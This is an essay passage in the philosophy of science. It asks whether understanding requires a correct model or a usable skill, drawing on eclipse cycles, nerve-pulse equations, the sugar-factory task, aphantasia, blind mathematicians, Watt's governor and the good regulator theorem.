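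Eclipses recur after 223 months because of how the moon moves. Its orbit is tilted about five degrees to the earth's, so at most full moons it passes above or below the earth's shadow. An eclipse happens only if the moon is full when it is close to the plane of the earth's orbit. The moon goes through 223 cycles of phases in 6,585.32 days, and it returns to the same crossing of that plane 242 times in 6,585.36 days. After 223 months, the moon is therefore full in almost the same place relative to that crossing. Someone who knows this can draw conclusions that don't follow from the count of months. They can say that if the two orbits lay in one plane, there would be an eclipse at every full moon, and that each series of eclipses dies out after some centuries because the small mismatch adds up.

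Toulmin drew the contrast too sharply. Anaximander's wheels don't exist, so by a strict representational standard he did not understand eclipses either. Steele (2025) explains in *The place of theory in Babylonian astral science* that historians still disagree about whether Babylonian astronomy was theoretical or merely fitted numbers to observations. Some of its schemes look like models. In one, the sun moves 30 degrees a month along part of its path and about 28 degrees along the rest. A scribe could have seen from this, before calculating, in which season the months run longer, which is close to the skill de Regt tests for. The count of 223 is a better example of forecasting without understanding than schemes like this one.

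### Taking the watch apart

Wesley Salmon, one of the main critics of Hempel's model of explanation, thought that we understand a thing when we know what it is made of and how it works. In a passage quoted in *Understanding Physics*, he describes taking apart an old-fashioned watch, a black box until then, and putting it back together, "seeing how each part functions in relation to all the others".

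On Salmon's account, we explain an event by showing its place in a network of causes, so he needed a way to tell causes from mere regularities. Suppose a rotating lamp casts a spot of light that moves along a wall. If you hold red glass in front of the lamp, the light stays red all the way to the wall. If you stick red film on the wall instead, the spot is red only while it crosses the film. The beam carries a mark and the moving spot does not, so only the beam is a causal process. This also settles the flagpole case, which was awkward for de Regt. The pole blocks light that would have reached the ground, while nothing travels from the shadow to the pole, so the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse.

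The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) uses a balloon to illustrate two kinds of explanation that Salmon distinguished. Saying that the balloon grew because the air in it got warmer gives its causal history. Salmon called the other kind constitutive explanation, which describes what goes on inside the balloon, where faster molecules strike the rubber harder. He worked mostly on causal histories. Philosophers known as the new mechanists took up constitutive explanation, mainly with examples from biology.

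*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from some starting condition to some end. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. A complete description includes every step, but biologists can hide a missing one behind a word such as "activate" or "encode". If they forget that the word only marks a missing step, they have what Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls "an illusion of understanding".

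Craver's main example is a model whose inventors denied that it explained anything. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse that travels along a squid's nerve fibre. In them, the membrane lets potassium through in proportion to *n*⁴, where *n* changes with voltage and time. One can think of four gates, each with a chance *n* of being open, that must all be open at once. If each gate is open half the time, potassium flows at one sixteenth of the maximum rate. But Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen the fourth power because it fitted their measurements, and they did not know what in the membrane let the potassium through. They could still calculate the shape and speed of the pulse, and physiologists later used the model for many kinds of nerve cell in many species. Researchers found the channels in the membrane only later, and the potassium channel does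 have four similar parts.

This case is harder for a pragmatist than the Babylonian one. Hodgkin and Huxley could use the equations as well as anyone, but they still thought they were missing the explanation. De Regt could say that they understood the pulse to some degree and were being modest. But he also claims that his account fits how practising scientists think about understanding, and Hodgkin and Huxley seem to have wanted more than a usable model.

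Craver gives a practical reason for wanting a correct account of the mechanism. Someone who knows why a regularity holds can tell when it will stop holding, which gives them more control. He illustrates this with experiments by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When Povinelli added a trap in the floor of the tube, only three of seven chimpanzees learned to push from the side that kept the peanut away from it. When he turned the tube over, making the trap harmless, those three kept pushing from the same side. Craver thinks they had learned a rule without seeing how the tube works. Their behavior after the tube was turned over is weak evidence for this, since the old rule still got them the peanut. The other four's failure to learn to avoid the trap is stronger evidence that the chimpanzees didn't see how the tube works.

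Boltzmann could have accepted this argument, since it treats a correct account as a means to control. Mechanists can answer that Craver was only giving sceptics a reason to care about explanation, but they still have to say what a correct account adds for someone who would already act correctly in every case.

### How it might work and how it does

Mechanists distinguish between describing how a mechanism might work and describing how it actually works. Machamer and colleagues illustrate this with the way cells make proteins, which are chains of amino acids in a particular order. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that the amino acids drop into differently shaped holes along a DNA molecule and then link up. The biologist James Watson knew that cells don't make proteins directly on DNA, so he proposed that the holes were in RNA, a related molecule. This mechanism would have produced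 the right kind of chain. But biologists then found that most of a cell's RNA hardly varies between species, although their DNA varies a great deal, so the holes would have been too alike to produce the species' different proteins. The cell actually copies the order from DNA onto messenger RNA, and small molecules called transfer RNAs bring the amino acids and pair up with the copy.

Machamer and colleagues hold that the holes made protein synthesis intelligible even though they don't exist. On their view, an explanation is intelligible if it shows how parts and activities could produce the result, whether or not they do. De Regt says something similar about theories. Craver (2014) is stricter and holds that a representation conveys explanatory information only if it describes the explanation that exists in the world. Most mechanists ask only for a model that is accurate enough for its purpose.

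Few people who hold this view ask for a visual image. Franklin-Hall (2016) writes in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that mechanists want a largely accurate model but don't insist on any one format. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mechanism can involve chance and feedback, and its parts need not push and pull or sit in one place. The model has to get the organisation right, meaning which parts there are, what they do, in what order and with what effect on one another. Jonas's diagram does this for the boiler, and a list of sentences would do it too.

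De Regt complains that the new mechanists define explanation as describing a mechanism but don't say why such descriptions give understanding. He answers that these descriptions let people see how the parts produce the behaviour, and that diagrams help because they are easier to work with than text. Machamer and colleagues do briefly suggest that we find activities intelligible because we have experienced similar ones. We see things move and collide, but we also feel ourselves push, pull and turn, and we may even grasp chemical attraction through our own likes and dislikes. If this is right, sight is important but not essential, and someone blind from birth could understand a pump as well as anyone.

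The mechanistic account does not extend to fundamental physics. De Regt points out that quantum physics does not allow for the kind of causal process Salmon described, so Salmon's account cannot cover every science. Mechanists accept that a fundamental law has no mechanism behind it. The spectrum of hydrogen is an example of this limit. In 1885 Johann Balmer found that its visible lines have wavelengths of 364.56 × *n*²/(*n*² − 4) nanometres, which gives 656 for *n* = 3 and 486 for *n* = 4. Craver says, plausibly, that the formula predicts the lines without explaining them. Quantum mechanics does explain them, using energy levels and an equation rather than parts that one could trace.

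### Is the explanation what counts?

Other representationalists therefore require a correct explanation, whether or not it describes a mechanism. Strevens and Khalifa hold different versions of this view. Strevens requires that the person grasp the explanation, because one can recite a correct explanation without understanding it. Khalifa treats knowledge of a good and correct explanation as an ideal. On his view, other insights, including the one Lipton found in Galileo's argument about falling bodies, give understanding to the extent that they offer the same benefits as that knowledge.

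Kelp objects with the case of a student who learns the correct explanation of why bodies fall as they do. Later she hears Aristotle's explanation, finds it just as good, and cannot choose between the two. Then she learns Galileo's argument, which lets her reject Aristotle's explanation. She seems to understand falling better than she did at the start, although the correct explanation she knows has not changed. Khalifa holds that knowing an explanation already requires being able to rule out its rivals. Kelp replies that people can come to know an explanation simply by being told it, which seems right. If so, understanding takes more than knowing even the best explanation.

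Mario Hubert, the philosopher who wrote *Understanding Physics*, holds that one can understand what a system is made of, or why something happens, without knowing how the parts bring it about. He calls knowing the mechanism "understanding-how" and considers it deeper than the other two kinds of understanding because it answers more questions.

One of Hubert's examples is entropy. Rudolf Clausius defined a change in entropy as the heat a body takes up divided by its temperature, and the second law of thermodynamics implies that the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. If someone removes a partition and a gas spreads from the left half of a box into the whole box, the law implies that the gas will never return to the left half. Boltzmann related entropy to the number of arrangements of the molecules that look the same from outside. Each molecule can be in either half, so with 100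 molecules only about one arrangement in 10³⁰ has them all on the left. With ten molecules it is one in 1,024, so the gas will sometimes return. Boltzmann's account explains why the law holds for large numbers of molecules and why it can fail for small ones.

Phyllis Illari has offered a pragmatic version of mechanistic understanding, in which scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a mechanistic explanation they can use. Hubert agrees that such explanations are useful but regards their usefulness as a side effect. Hubert thinks they give understanding because we learn from them what the world is like.

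### The elephant and the passive knower

Kelp holds that a woman who invents a history of the Indian elephant that happens to be true has gained no understanding. This verdict is awkward for some representationalists as well as for pragmatists. Her explanation is correct and she seems to grasp it, so she understands according to Strevens's definition, taken literally. Only someone who thinks understanding requires knowledge can exclude her, since a lucky guess is not knowledge.

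A pragmatist could reply to Kelp that someone who acquired a perfect golf swing by accident still has one, and that perhaps the woman understands elephants but has no right to be confident that she does. A better reply is to agree with Kelp that she is missing something, but to describe it as an ability that biologists have. Suppose a colleague shows her genetic evidence that seems to contradict the story. A biologist who had worked out the same history from fossils could weigh the new evidence against the old. The woman has no other evidence, so she must either give up a true story or cling to it.

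The being that knows everything but cannot infer anything is supposed to show that one can understand without any such abilities. Kelp assumes that the being's knowledge is well connected, meaning that it holds some beliefs on the basis of others, in a way that reflects what explains or supports what. Kelp concedes that without these connections the being might understand little or nothing. But believing one thing on the basis of another is very close to inferring it. If the being could never get from one belief to the other, it is hard to say what connects them.

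Kelp can also count the omniscient being as understanding by asking only whether it knows enough for the task at hand, supposing it also had the skills to do it. This test works well for a dyslexic student who understands the material but cannot show it in an examination. But the student can think about the material, and the omniscient being cannot think. If we may add any skill we like, a library would pass too. Kelp can reply that a library knows nothing, but many philosophers hold that believing something partly consists in being ready to reason and act on it, and this being never is. The case therefore doesn't refute the pragmatic account. At most it shows that people can understand things without exercising their abilities, as an engineer does while asleep.

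### False models that help

Representationalists also face a problem, because scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law describes molecules that take up no room and exert no forces on one another. Physics students learn about slopes from frictionless planes. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, concludes that we must either give up the idea that understanding requires truth or admit that in many practical cases, perhaps all, scientists have no understanding. He takes the first option because he considers understanding a skill. According to Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, the philosopher Catherine Elgin holds that understanding sometimes results from departing from the truth.

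Strevens answers that the false parts of a good model indicate which factors make no difference, so what people understand through the model is still true. On a slope of 30 degrees, a body without friction accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. A glider on a cushion of air, with a friction coefficient of about 0.001, accelerates at 4.89. A physicist who leaves out friction for the glider is in effect making the true claim that friction hardly matters there. A wooden crate with a coefficient of 0.3 accelerates at only 2.4, so leaving out friction for the crate would be a mistake.

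Strevens's answer works well for Boltzmann's rigid dumbbell, which leaves out vibrations that hardly matter at room temperature. It doesn't work for the electron as a spinning ball, because in that picture the spinning accounts for the magnetism. Strevens would have to say that the ball helped physicists find the right results but did not make them understand why electrons are magnets. This seems acceptable, and it is roughly what Einstein thought in 1926. De Regt has the opposite difficulty, because if a false theory can give understanding whenever people can use it successfully, he needs another way to say what was wrong with the spinning ball.

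Spagnesi, in *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, examines recent views on which a false model is a tool for deriving truths, and only the truths belong to our understanding. Spagnesi accepts this but thinks it is incomplete. A community might explain human behaviour with an astrological model and, by a fluke, get the explanations right. They would have derived truths from the model without understanding human behaviour. Spagnesi therefore also requires scientists to use a model as a standard, compare it systematically with what really happens, and explain the differences.

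For example, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar for one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin. The van der Waals equation corrects this by adding 1.1 bar because the molecules take up room and subtracting 3.6 bar because they attract one another. This gives 22.4 bar, which is close to the measured value. Someone who compares the false law with the real gas can thus learn how much each factor matters. For nitrogen at room temperature, the difference between the law and the real gas stays small up to about 200 bar, so one can use the law without correction.

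Spagnesi's proposal explains better than Strevens's why physicists keep using a model where it fails. It also brings the pragmatic and representational accounts closer together, because comparing a model with the world and correcting it is a skill. Spagnesi still requires the final explanations to be true. This requirement may be hard to apply to a whole science, where people often need several models at once. Eric Hochstein argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that such models simplify in different ways and would contradict one another if combined.

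### Feeling and skill

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that scientists and laypeople rely on a feeling of understanding to tell whether an explanation is correct, and that they shouldn't. Trout says two well-known biases make this feeling unreliable. People are generally overconfident about what they know. And once they have learned how something turned out, they tend to think they could have predicted it, which makes a later explanation seem better than it is. Astronomers had this feeling about Ptolemy's circles, and doctors had it for centuries about the four humours. Trout thinks the feeling has value only if the explanation is accurate.

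De Regt answered this challenge by defending a pragmatic kind of understanding that still matters for knowledge. On his view, understanding is a skill, so it can be tested. A student may feel as sure about gases as Keil's subjects felt about bicycles, yet be unable to say what happens to a gas's pressure when its volume is halved.

This frees de Regt from the charge that he relies on a feeling, but it doesn't answer Trout's demand for accuracy. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston were skilled at using the theory. They thought that a metal loses phlogiston when it burns and turns to powder, and that charcoal is full of phlogiston. They concluded that heating the powder with charcoal should give back the metal, and it does. By de Regt's standards they had a good claim to understand this, at least until they had to explain why the powder weighs more than the metal despite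 supposedly having lost phlogiston. De Regt can say that they then stopped understanding it, even though they had forgotten nothing and could still recover the metal, whereas Trout would say that they had never understood it.

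## Can people control or understand a system they cannot picture?

The chemists who believed in phlogiston could say what they thought was happening, but psychologists have also studied people who learn to run a system and cannot say how it works. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) put people in charge of simple computer-simulated systems. In the best known, a sugar factory, the participant hires between 100 and 1,200 workers each turn, in whole hundreds, and then sees how much sugar the factory has made. The goal is to reach 9,000 tons and stay there.

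The managers don't know the rule that determines the output. With the workforce *W* in hundreds and the output *P* in thousands of tons, it is

new *P* = 2*W* − old *P* + *N*,

where *N* is −1, 0 or +1 at random. Output can't fall below 1,000 tons or rise above 12,000.

Suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tons with 600 workers, and ignore *N* for now. If the manager hires 900 workers, the obvious number for making 9,000 tons, the factory makes 12,000 tons, because 2 × 9 − 6 is 12. If the manager then keeps all 900, the next output is 18 − 12, or 6,000 tons, and output continues to alternate between 12,000 and 6,000 tons. Random noise makes this pattern harder to see and causes swings of its own, which a constant workforce does not damp.

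A manager can stop the swings by choosing a workforce, in hundreds, halfway between the last output and the target, both in thousands of tons. After an output of 6,000 tons, the manager needs 750 workers, though either 700 or 800 brings output within 1,000 tons of the target, which the experimenters counted as a success. After 12,000 tons, the manager needs 1,050. So a manager whose 900 workers have just made too much sugar should hire more, which few people would guess.

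Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering questions about them, such as what the output would be after a given change in the workforce. People who were told how the system worked answered more questions correctly but controlled it no better, unless they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. Practice seems to have given people Marta's kind of knowledge, while instruction gave them Jonas's.

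### What the managers had learned

But the practised managers were much less skilled than Marta. In a later experiment, reported in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, Dienes and Fahey trained 20 volunteers for two blocks of 40 turns. The volunteers succeeded on an average of 8.2 turns in the first block and 13.0 in the second. Someone who hired workers at random would succeed on about 5 turns in 40, and someone who knew the rule would succeed on about 33, since the noise would spoil the rest.

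It is also unclear how much their poor answers reveal. Berry and Broadbent found that the better people controlled a system, the worse they tended to answer, and many psychologists took this as a sign of two competing kinds of learning, one of them unconscious. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) offers a simpler explanation. With 12 levels of output and 12 possible workforces, the factory has 144 combinations. A manager who keeps output near 9,000 tons sees the same few repeatedly, while one who struggles sees many more, and the questions come from the whole range. Buchner and colleagues tested 38 students in Bonn. As they expected, good managers had seen fewer combinations, and those who had seen more answered more questions correctly, although this held only under certain conditions. The students got about 5 of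 12 questions right, when guessing would have given them at most 3.

In 1995 Zoltán Dienes and Richard Fahey tested what such managers can do in situations they haven't met. They trained people on the factory, then asked them questions such as what to do if they had just employed 400 workers and the output was 8,000 tons. People did no better than chance in new situations, but where they had done the right thing before, they tended to do it again. The same happened when people managed the friendliness of a simulated person instead. Dienes and Fahey concluded that people had learned a look-up table, with an entry for each situation that had gone well. The table was much like the card that Marta left for her nephew, except that people had filled it in from their own experience.

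The 20 volunteers gave the same result. They chose a correct workforce for 26 per cent of the output levels they had met in training and 7 per cent of those they had not. The second figure is rough because there are only 12 levels and most people had met nearly all of them. Whether they chose correctly did not depend on whether they recognised the level from training. Larry Squire and Mary Frambach had found that people with amnesia at first learned such tasks as well as other people, so this kind of learning probably doesn't require conscious memory.

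Dienes and Fahey's results support Boltzmann's reply to the objection that people can learn to handle a system, such as the sugar factory, without understanding it, contrary to his definition. The managers cope with familiar situations but fail in unfamiliar ones, so they don't meet the disturbance condition. They also fail de Regt's test, since they can't tell what follows from a change.

Some people can eventually explain what they are doing. In a study by William Stanley and colleagues, managers wrote complete instructions after every ten turns, and other people then tried to run the system by following them. When a manager suddenly improved, the instructions helped other people only if the manager had written them at least 40 turns after the improvement. A correct account therefore can't have produced the skill, at least not one the managers could put into words.

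The instructed group is harder for the pragmatic account to handle, because they got better at predicting the factory's behavior but not at running it. A pragmatist can say they partly understood the factory, but must then decide how much each ability counts.

The sugar factory task can't test the mechanists' claim that understanding a system requires knowing its parts, because the simulation consists only of an equation, with no boilers or workers. Anyone who knows the equation therefore has the whole correct account. The advice to hire halfway between the last output and the target also works at every output level, and a person can follow it without picturing anything.

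### Animating a pulley

A diagram of a pulley system shows all of its parts. Hegarty and Sims (1994), in *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning*, showed students drawings in which a rope ran over and under several pulleys to a weight. The students had to say whether the sentence above each drawing was true. Some sentences described how the parts were connected, such as "The lower pulley is attached to the weight." Others described what would happen when somebody pulled the free end of the rope, such as "The upper left pulley turns counterclockwise." To check the second kind, the students had to imagine the parts moving.

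Hegarty and Sims chose 33 students with either high or low scores on a test that involves imagining folding a piece of paper, punching a hole in it and unfolding it. The students made mistakes on 1 to 3 per cent of the sentences about connections and 11 per cent of those about motion. The low scorers made more mistakes about motion, especially when the pulley was far from the pulled end of the rope. The high scorers were fairly accurate throughout. Scores on the folding test correlated at −0.70 with errors, though leaving out students with middling scores probably inflated this figure.

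People seem to work out how a pulley system moves one step at a time. They reason that the rope moves right over the first pulley, so that pulley turns clockwise, so the next stretch of rope moves up, and so on. In *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation*, Hegarty reviews this research and explains why people can't simply be watching a moving picture in their heads. If they were, every pulley would start turning at once, and they could look straight at the one they were asked about. Instead, they take longer to judge a pulley the further it is along the rope, and their eyes move over that pulley and the ones before it, but not the ones after it. This gives mechanists strong evidence that people think about machines as a chain of steps.

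Mental simulation also includes things that nobody can see. If a wide glass and a narrow glass are equally tall and contain water to the same height, the wide one spills first when they are tilted. With the water 2 centimetres below the rim, a glass 8 centimetres wide spills at about 27 degrees and one 4 centimetres wide at 45 degrees. The psychologist Daniel Schwartz found that people do very badly when they predict which glass will spill first from what they know. But when they shut their eyes and tilt an empty glass until the imagined water would spill, they almost always tilt the narrow one further. They tilt the glass further still if they imagine molasses instead of water. They can't do the task lying down, when the glass is at the usual angle to their bodies but not to gravity. When they open their eyes, almost all of them adjust the tilt, which they would have no reason to do if they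 had been following an accurate visual image.

It is hard to say whether these people understand how water pours. They give the wrong answer in words but the right one with their hands, and unlike the sugar managers, who could not adapt to a new situation, they can adjust to a different glass or liquid. Wilkenfeld's version of the pragmatic account fits them best, since it doesn't require them to describe their internal representation of the glass. Strevens would presumably deny that they understand, since they can't give a correct explanation.

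People often stop simulating once they have found a rule. Schwartz and John Black gave people rows of interlocking gears and asked which way the last one would turn. People began by imagining each gear turning, often with hand movements, then noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions and used that rule instead. With the rule, a person can tell that the last of 101 gears turns the same way as the first, because 101 is odd, without imagining each gear. Munoz Rubke (2025), in *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*, concludes from the overall evidence that mechanical reasoning mixes simulation with beliefs about how the world works and rules of thumb derived from those beliefs.

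### People who see nothing in their mind's eye

Some people report that they cannot form visual images at all. Psychologists call this aphantasia. They usually identify it with a questionnaire that asks people to imagine sixteen things, such as a rising sun, and to rate each image from 1 (no image) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities* combines data from 9,063 people, of whom 0.9 per cent have aphantasia. Other estimates reach about 4 per cent, depending on the cutoff researchers use.

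People who say they have no mental images seem to be sincere. *Aphantasia reimagined* (Phillips, 2025) reviews several tests that don't depend on what people say about their images. When most people imagine something bright, their pupils shrink slightly, and when they read a frightening story, they sweat. People with aphantasia show neither reaction, although they do sweat when they see frightening pictures.

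Yet people with aphantasia do well at tasks that psychologists had used for decades to measure mental imagery. In the best-known task, people see drawings of two objects made of blocks and decide whether one is a rotated version of the other. People take longer when the two orientations are further apart, as if they were turning one object in their minds at a steady speed. Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024), in *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia linked to differences*, found the same pattern in people with aphantasia, who took longer than other people but made fewer mistakes. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, from the same year, likewise reports that they are equally or more accurate and tend to be slower.

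Phillips, a philosopher who considers himself aphantasic, explains this by separating two kinds of imagery. Visual-object imagery represents how things look, including their colour, brightness and shine. Spatial imagery represents where things are, what shape they have and how they move, and it could come from touch as well as sight. Phillips argues that most people with aphantasia lack only visual-object imagery, and that the usual questionnaire asks only about that kind. When researchers ask about spatial imagery separately, people with aphantasia report at least as much of it as others do. Brain injuries can also damage either kind without damaging the other. In a sample of 434 people, 3.1 per cent reported lacking visual-object imagery and 3.5 per cent spatial imagery, but only one person reported lacking both.

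Kay and colleagues give a different explanation. Their participants with aphantasia said that they mostly used logical criteria instead of imagining a rotation. They might, for example, count the blocks in each arm and check which way each arm bends. Both explanations are probably right for some people and some tasks. M.X., a patient who had lost his visual imagery, judged rotated letters as quickly and accurately as other people, and his brain produced the electrical signal that normally accompanies mental rotation. The signal was missing for mirror-image letters, and he may have used another method for those.

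The most direct evidence that visual imagery matters comes from navigation. In *Aphantasia is associated with spatial memory and navigation difficulties*, Li, Coutrot and colleagues (2026) had 63 people with aphantasia and 99 others play a mobile game in which players study a map and then find their way through a virtual landscape. The two groups were equally fast on easy levels, but the people with aphantasia took substantially longer on hard ones. Li and colleagues conclude that visual imagery is central to navigation when people have to recall complex visual information. But the task depends on remembering something one has seen, so the result doesn't show that people who can't visualise a town are unable to understand how its streets connect.

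Visual images may even hinder reasoning. In *The impact of mental images on reasoning*, typical imagers solved easily visualised reasoning problems more slowly than spatial ones. The result for people with aphantasia was inconclusive.

Nobody seems to have tested people with aphantasia on Hegarty's pulley problems, but *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition* (Balaban and Ullman, 2025) implies that they should do well. In a computer game, one part of the program calculates where every object will be next, and another part draws the scene. The first part can run without the second, and Balaban and Ullman argue that the mind has a similar division. On this view, a person with aphantasia can work out where a falling cup will land without being able to picture it landing.

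People with aphantasia are not rare in science. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who first surveyed mental imagery, exaggerated when he wrote that "scientific men as a class have feeble powers of visual representation" (quoted in *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye*). When William Brewer and Marlene Schommer-Aikins repeated his survey with modern scientists, they found none who lacked visual imagery entirely and very few who had little. But *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* reports that, among people with unusually weak or strong imagery who wrote to researchers after news reports about aphantasia, those with aphantasia were more likely to work in science or mathematics. These people were not a random sample, so the finding can't show that aphantasia leads people into science, but it does show that a person can have a career in science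 without forming visual images.

### Blind geometers

Blind mathematicians provide a stronger test, because geometry seems the most visual part of mathematics. In 1957 Stephen Smale proved that a sphere can turn inside out without tearing or creasing if its surface can pass through itself. Even sighted mathematicians found this hard to believe, and the proof gave them no practical way to see how it happens. Bernard Morin, a French mathematician blind since age six, worked out one of the first explicit ways of doing it and made clay models of the stages. Morin thought that we form our spatial imagination by handling objects, and that being inside or outside something has more to do with hands than with eyes.

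Morin could see until he was six, so he may have kept some visual memories. Nicholas Saunderson could not have kept many, because he lost his sight to smallpox at about age one. In 1711 he became Lucasian Professor at Cambridge, the post Newton had held, and he lectured on optics. He worked with a board on which he could feel geometrical figures made of pins and thread. According to studies Phillips cites, ordinary people born blind can also do mental rotation, and they too take longer for larger angles.

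Saunderson presumably had no visual image of a triangle, but his board preserved the spatial relations between its corners. His case and Morin's therefore refute only the claim that understanding requires a visual image. They do not show whether a person could understand geometry without any spatial representation, and they are compatible with Schrödinger's demand for a description in space and time. A better test of that demand would be whether someone with neither visual nor spatial imagery could understand how a machine works. Such a person might manage with rules like the one for gears, but studies of aphantasia have hardly looked at this.

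### Devices that people only think they understand

Being able to see a machine's parts can make people think they understand it when they don't. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet, a piano key and a helicopter. The participants then wrote the fullest explanation they could of how some of these devices work, and rated their understanding again. They gave another rating after answering a question that requires knowing the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Their ratings fell, but they rated their new understanding higher after reading an expert's explanation, so the fall was not just because they were becoming more modest.

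A pragmatist might object that the ratings fell because people came to interpret the question differently. Someone who says she understands a zip may mean that she can use one, and realise only later that the psychologist wants an explanation. But Rozenblit and Keil had explained the scale beforehand, with examples of what a person at different levels would know about a crossbow. They also found that people judged their knowledge of procedures, such as how to bake biscuits, far more accurately than their knowledge of how things work.

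The illusion was strongest for devices whose working parts are visible. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people confuse what they can work out while looking at a device with what they already know. A cyclist can look down and see how the chain connects the pedals to the wheel, so she feels that she knows it even though she has never needed to remember it. This counts against treating a vivid picture as evidence of understanding, since a picture may increase confidence more than knowledge.

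Later researchers found the illusion in other topics. Philip Fernbach and colleagues, as summarized in Kling, *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asked people to explain in detail how political policies work. People then rated their own understanding lower and became more moderate in their opinions, but listing reasons for an opinion had neither effect. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* reports that people's ratings fell again in a second session, by more than in the first, so failing once does not end their overconfidence.

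In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers (2023) complicates the standard explanation with the finding that people became less confident that they understood one thing after trying to explain something unrelated. Failing to explain a zip can't show someone a particular gap in her knowledge of helicopters. If she then rates her understanding of helicopters lower, she may have realised that she overestimates herself in general, or she may simply have lost confidence. The fall in ratings therefore doesn't measure exactly how little people know about each device.

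Both sides of the philosophical dispute can accept these results. The results confirm Trout's warning about the feeling of understanding, but de Regt doesn't rely on that feeling. They also don't show that understanding is the same as being able to explain, because asking for an explanation tests whether people can put what they know into words, and the people who tilted the glasses correctly would have failed that test.

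*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may suffer from the same illusion, and Keil agrees that they may not differ much from laypeople. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil 2010) describes laypeople's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and holds that science succeeds because scientists learn to rely on what other people understand. This raises a difficulty for Boltzmann's definition. The owner of Marta's building knows nothing about boilers, but whenever something goes wrong he does the right thing by calling Marta. Boltzmann would hardly say that he understands the boiler, so the definition must require that a person can work out the right action without passing the problem to someone else.

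## Does success at prediction or control show that there is a correct model inside?

The owner of Marta's building could also have a machine run the boiler. Automatic controllers are a good test of the pragmatic and representational accounts because one can open a controller and look at what is inside. If nothing could control a system well without containing a correct model of it, then anything that controlled a system well would also represent it correctly, and the two accounts would mostly agree about who understands what.

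### The arms of Watt's governor

James Watt's steam engines often drove many machines in a mill at once. Whenever a worker disconnected a machine, the engine had less to drive and sped up. In 1788 Watt fitted a governor to prevent this. It has a vertical spindle, geared to the engine's flywheel, and two hinged arms with a heavy ball at the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and rise. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows and the arms sink again.

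At a steady speed, the angle φ between each arm and the spindle satisfies cos φ = *g*/(*l*ω²), where *g* is the strength of gravity, *l* the length of the arm and ω the spindle's rate of rotation. Arms 30 centimetres long stand at 34 degrees when the spindle turns 60 times a minute and at 45 degrees when it turns 65 times.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that a mind might work without representations. He compared the governor with an imaginary computerised one that measures the engine's speed, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it, and repeats. The computerised governor needs a symbol for the speed. In Watt's governor, the arms and the engine continually affect each other, and a pair of equations describes how. Van Gelder held that calling the arm angle a representation of the speed adds nothing to these equations. Many things correlate without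 one representing the other, and here even the correlation fails while the speed is changing, because the arms take time to move.

Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that the arm angle does stand for the engine's speed. The valve responds to the arms, and the arms can regulate the steam only because their angle varies with the speed. Bechtel also distinguishes whether something stands in for something else from what format it has, so van Gelder's comparison shows at most that the governor contains no symbols. The delay doesn't refute Bechtel, since a slow thermometer still measures temperature. The obvious explanation of why an engine briefly runs too fast after a machine stops is that the arms haven't caught up yet, which treats their angle as an outdated reading of the speed.

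But even if Bechtel is right, the arms represent only one number. Nothing in the governor represents the boiler, the machines in the mill, or how the valve affects the engine. The governor contains a gauge rather than a model, and its success shows that a controller with only one task may need to represent very little.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970), however, seem to prove in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that good regulation requires making a model. They concluded that the brain must therefore model its environment insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently.

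In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability, and the regulator responds with an action. The state and the action together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcomes vary as little as possible, with variation measured by entropy. Two outcomes that occur equally often have an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them occurs 90 per cent of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if the outcome is always the same, it is zero.

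If a regulator keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible, all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from one action to another would make the outcomes more uneven and lower the entropy further. One can therefore remove all but one of these actions without raising the entropy, which leaves a rule that assigns a single action to each state. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because this mapping from states to actions connects the two.

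This is a very weak sense of "model". A photographer who nails a blind shut keeps the darkroom dark in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The outcome never varies, and the blind has one "action" for each state of the weather, which is to stay shut. By the theorem's definition, the blind is therefore a model of the weather. The measure of success is also odd, because it depends on how much the outcome varies and not on whether the outcome is good. Conant and Ashby mention airports as an example of a system to regulate, but a control tower that made every plane crash would count as successful, since the entropy of its outcomes would be zero.

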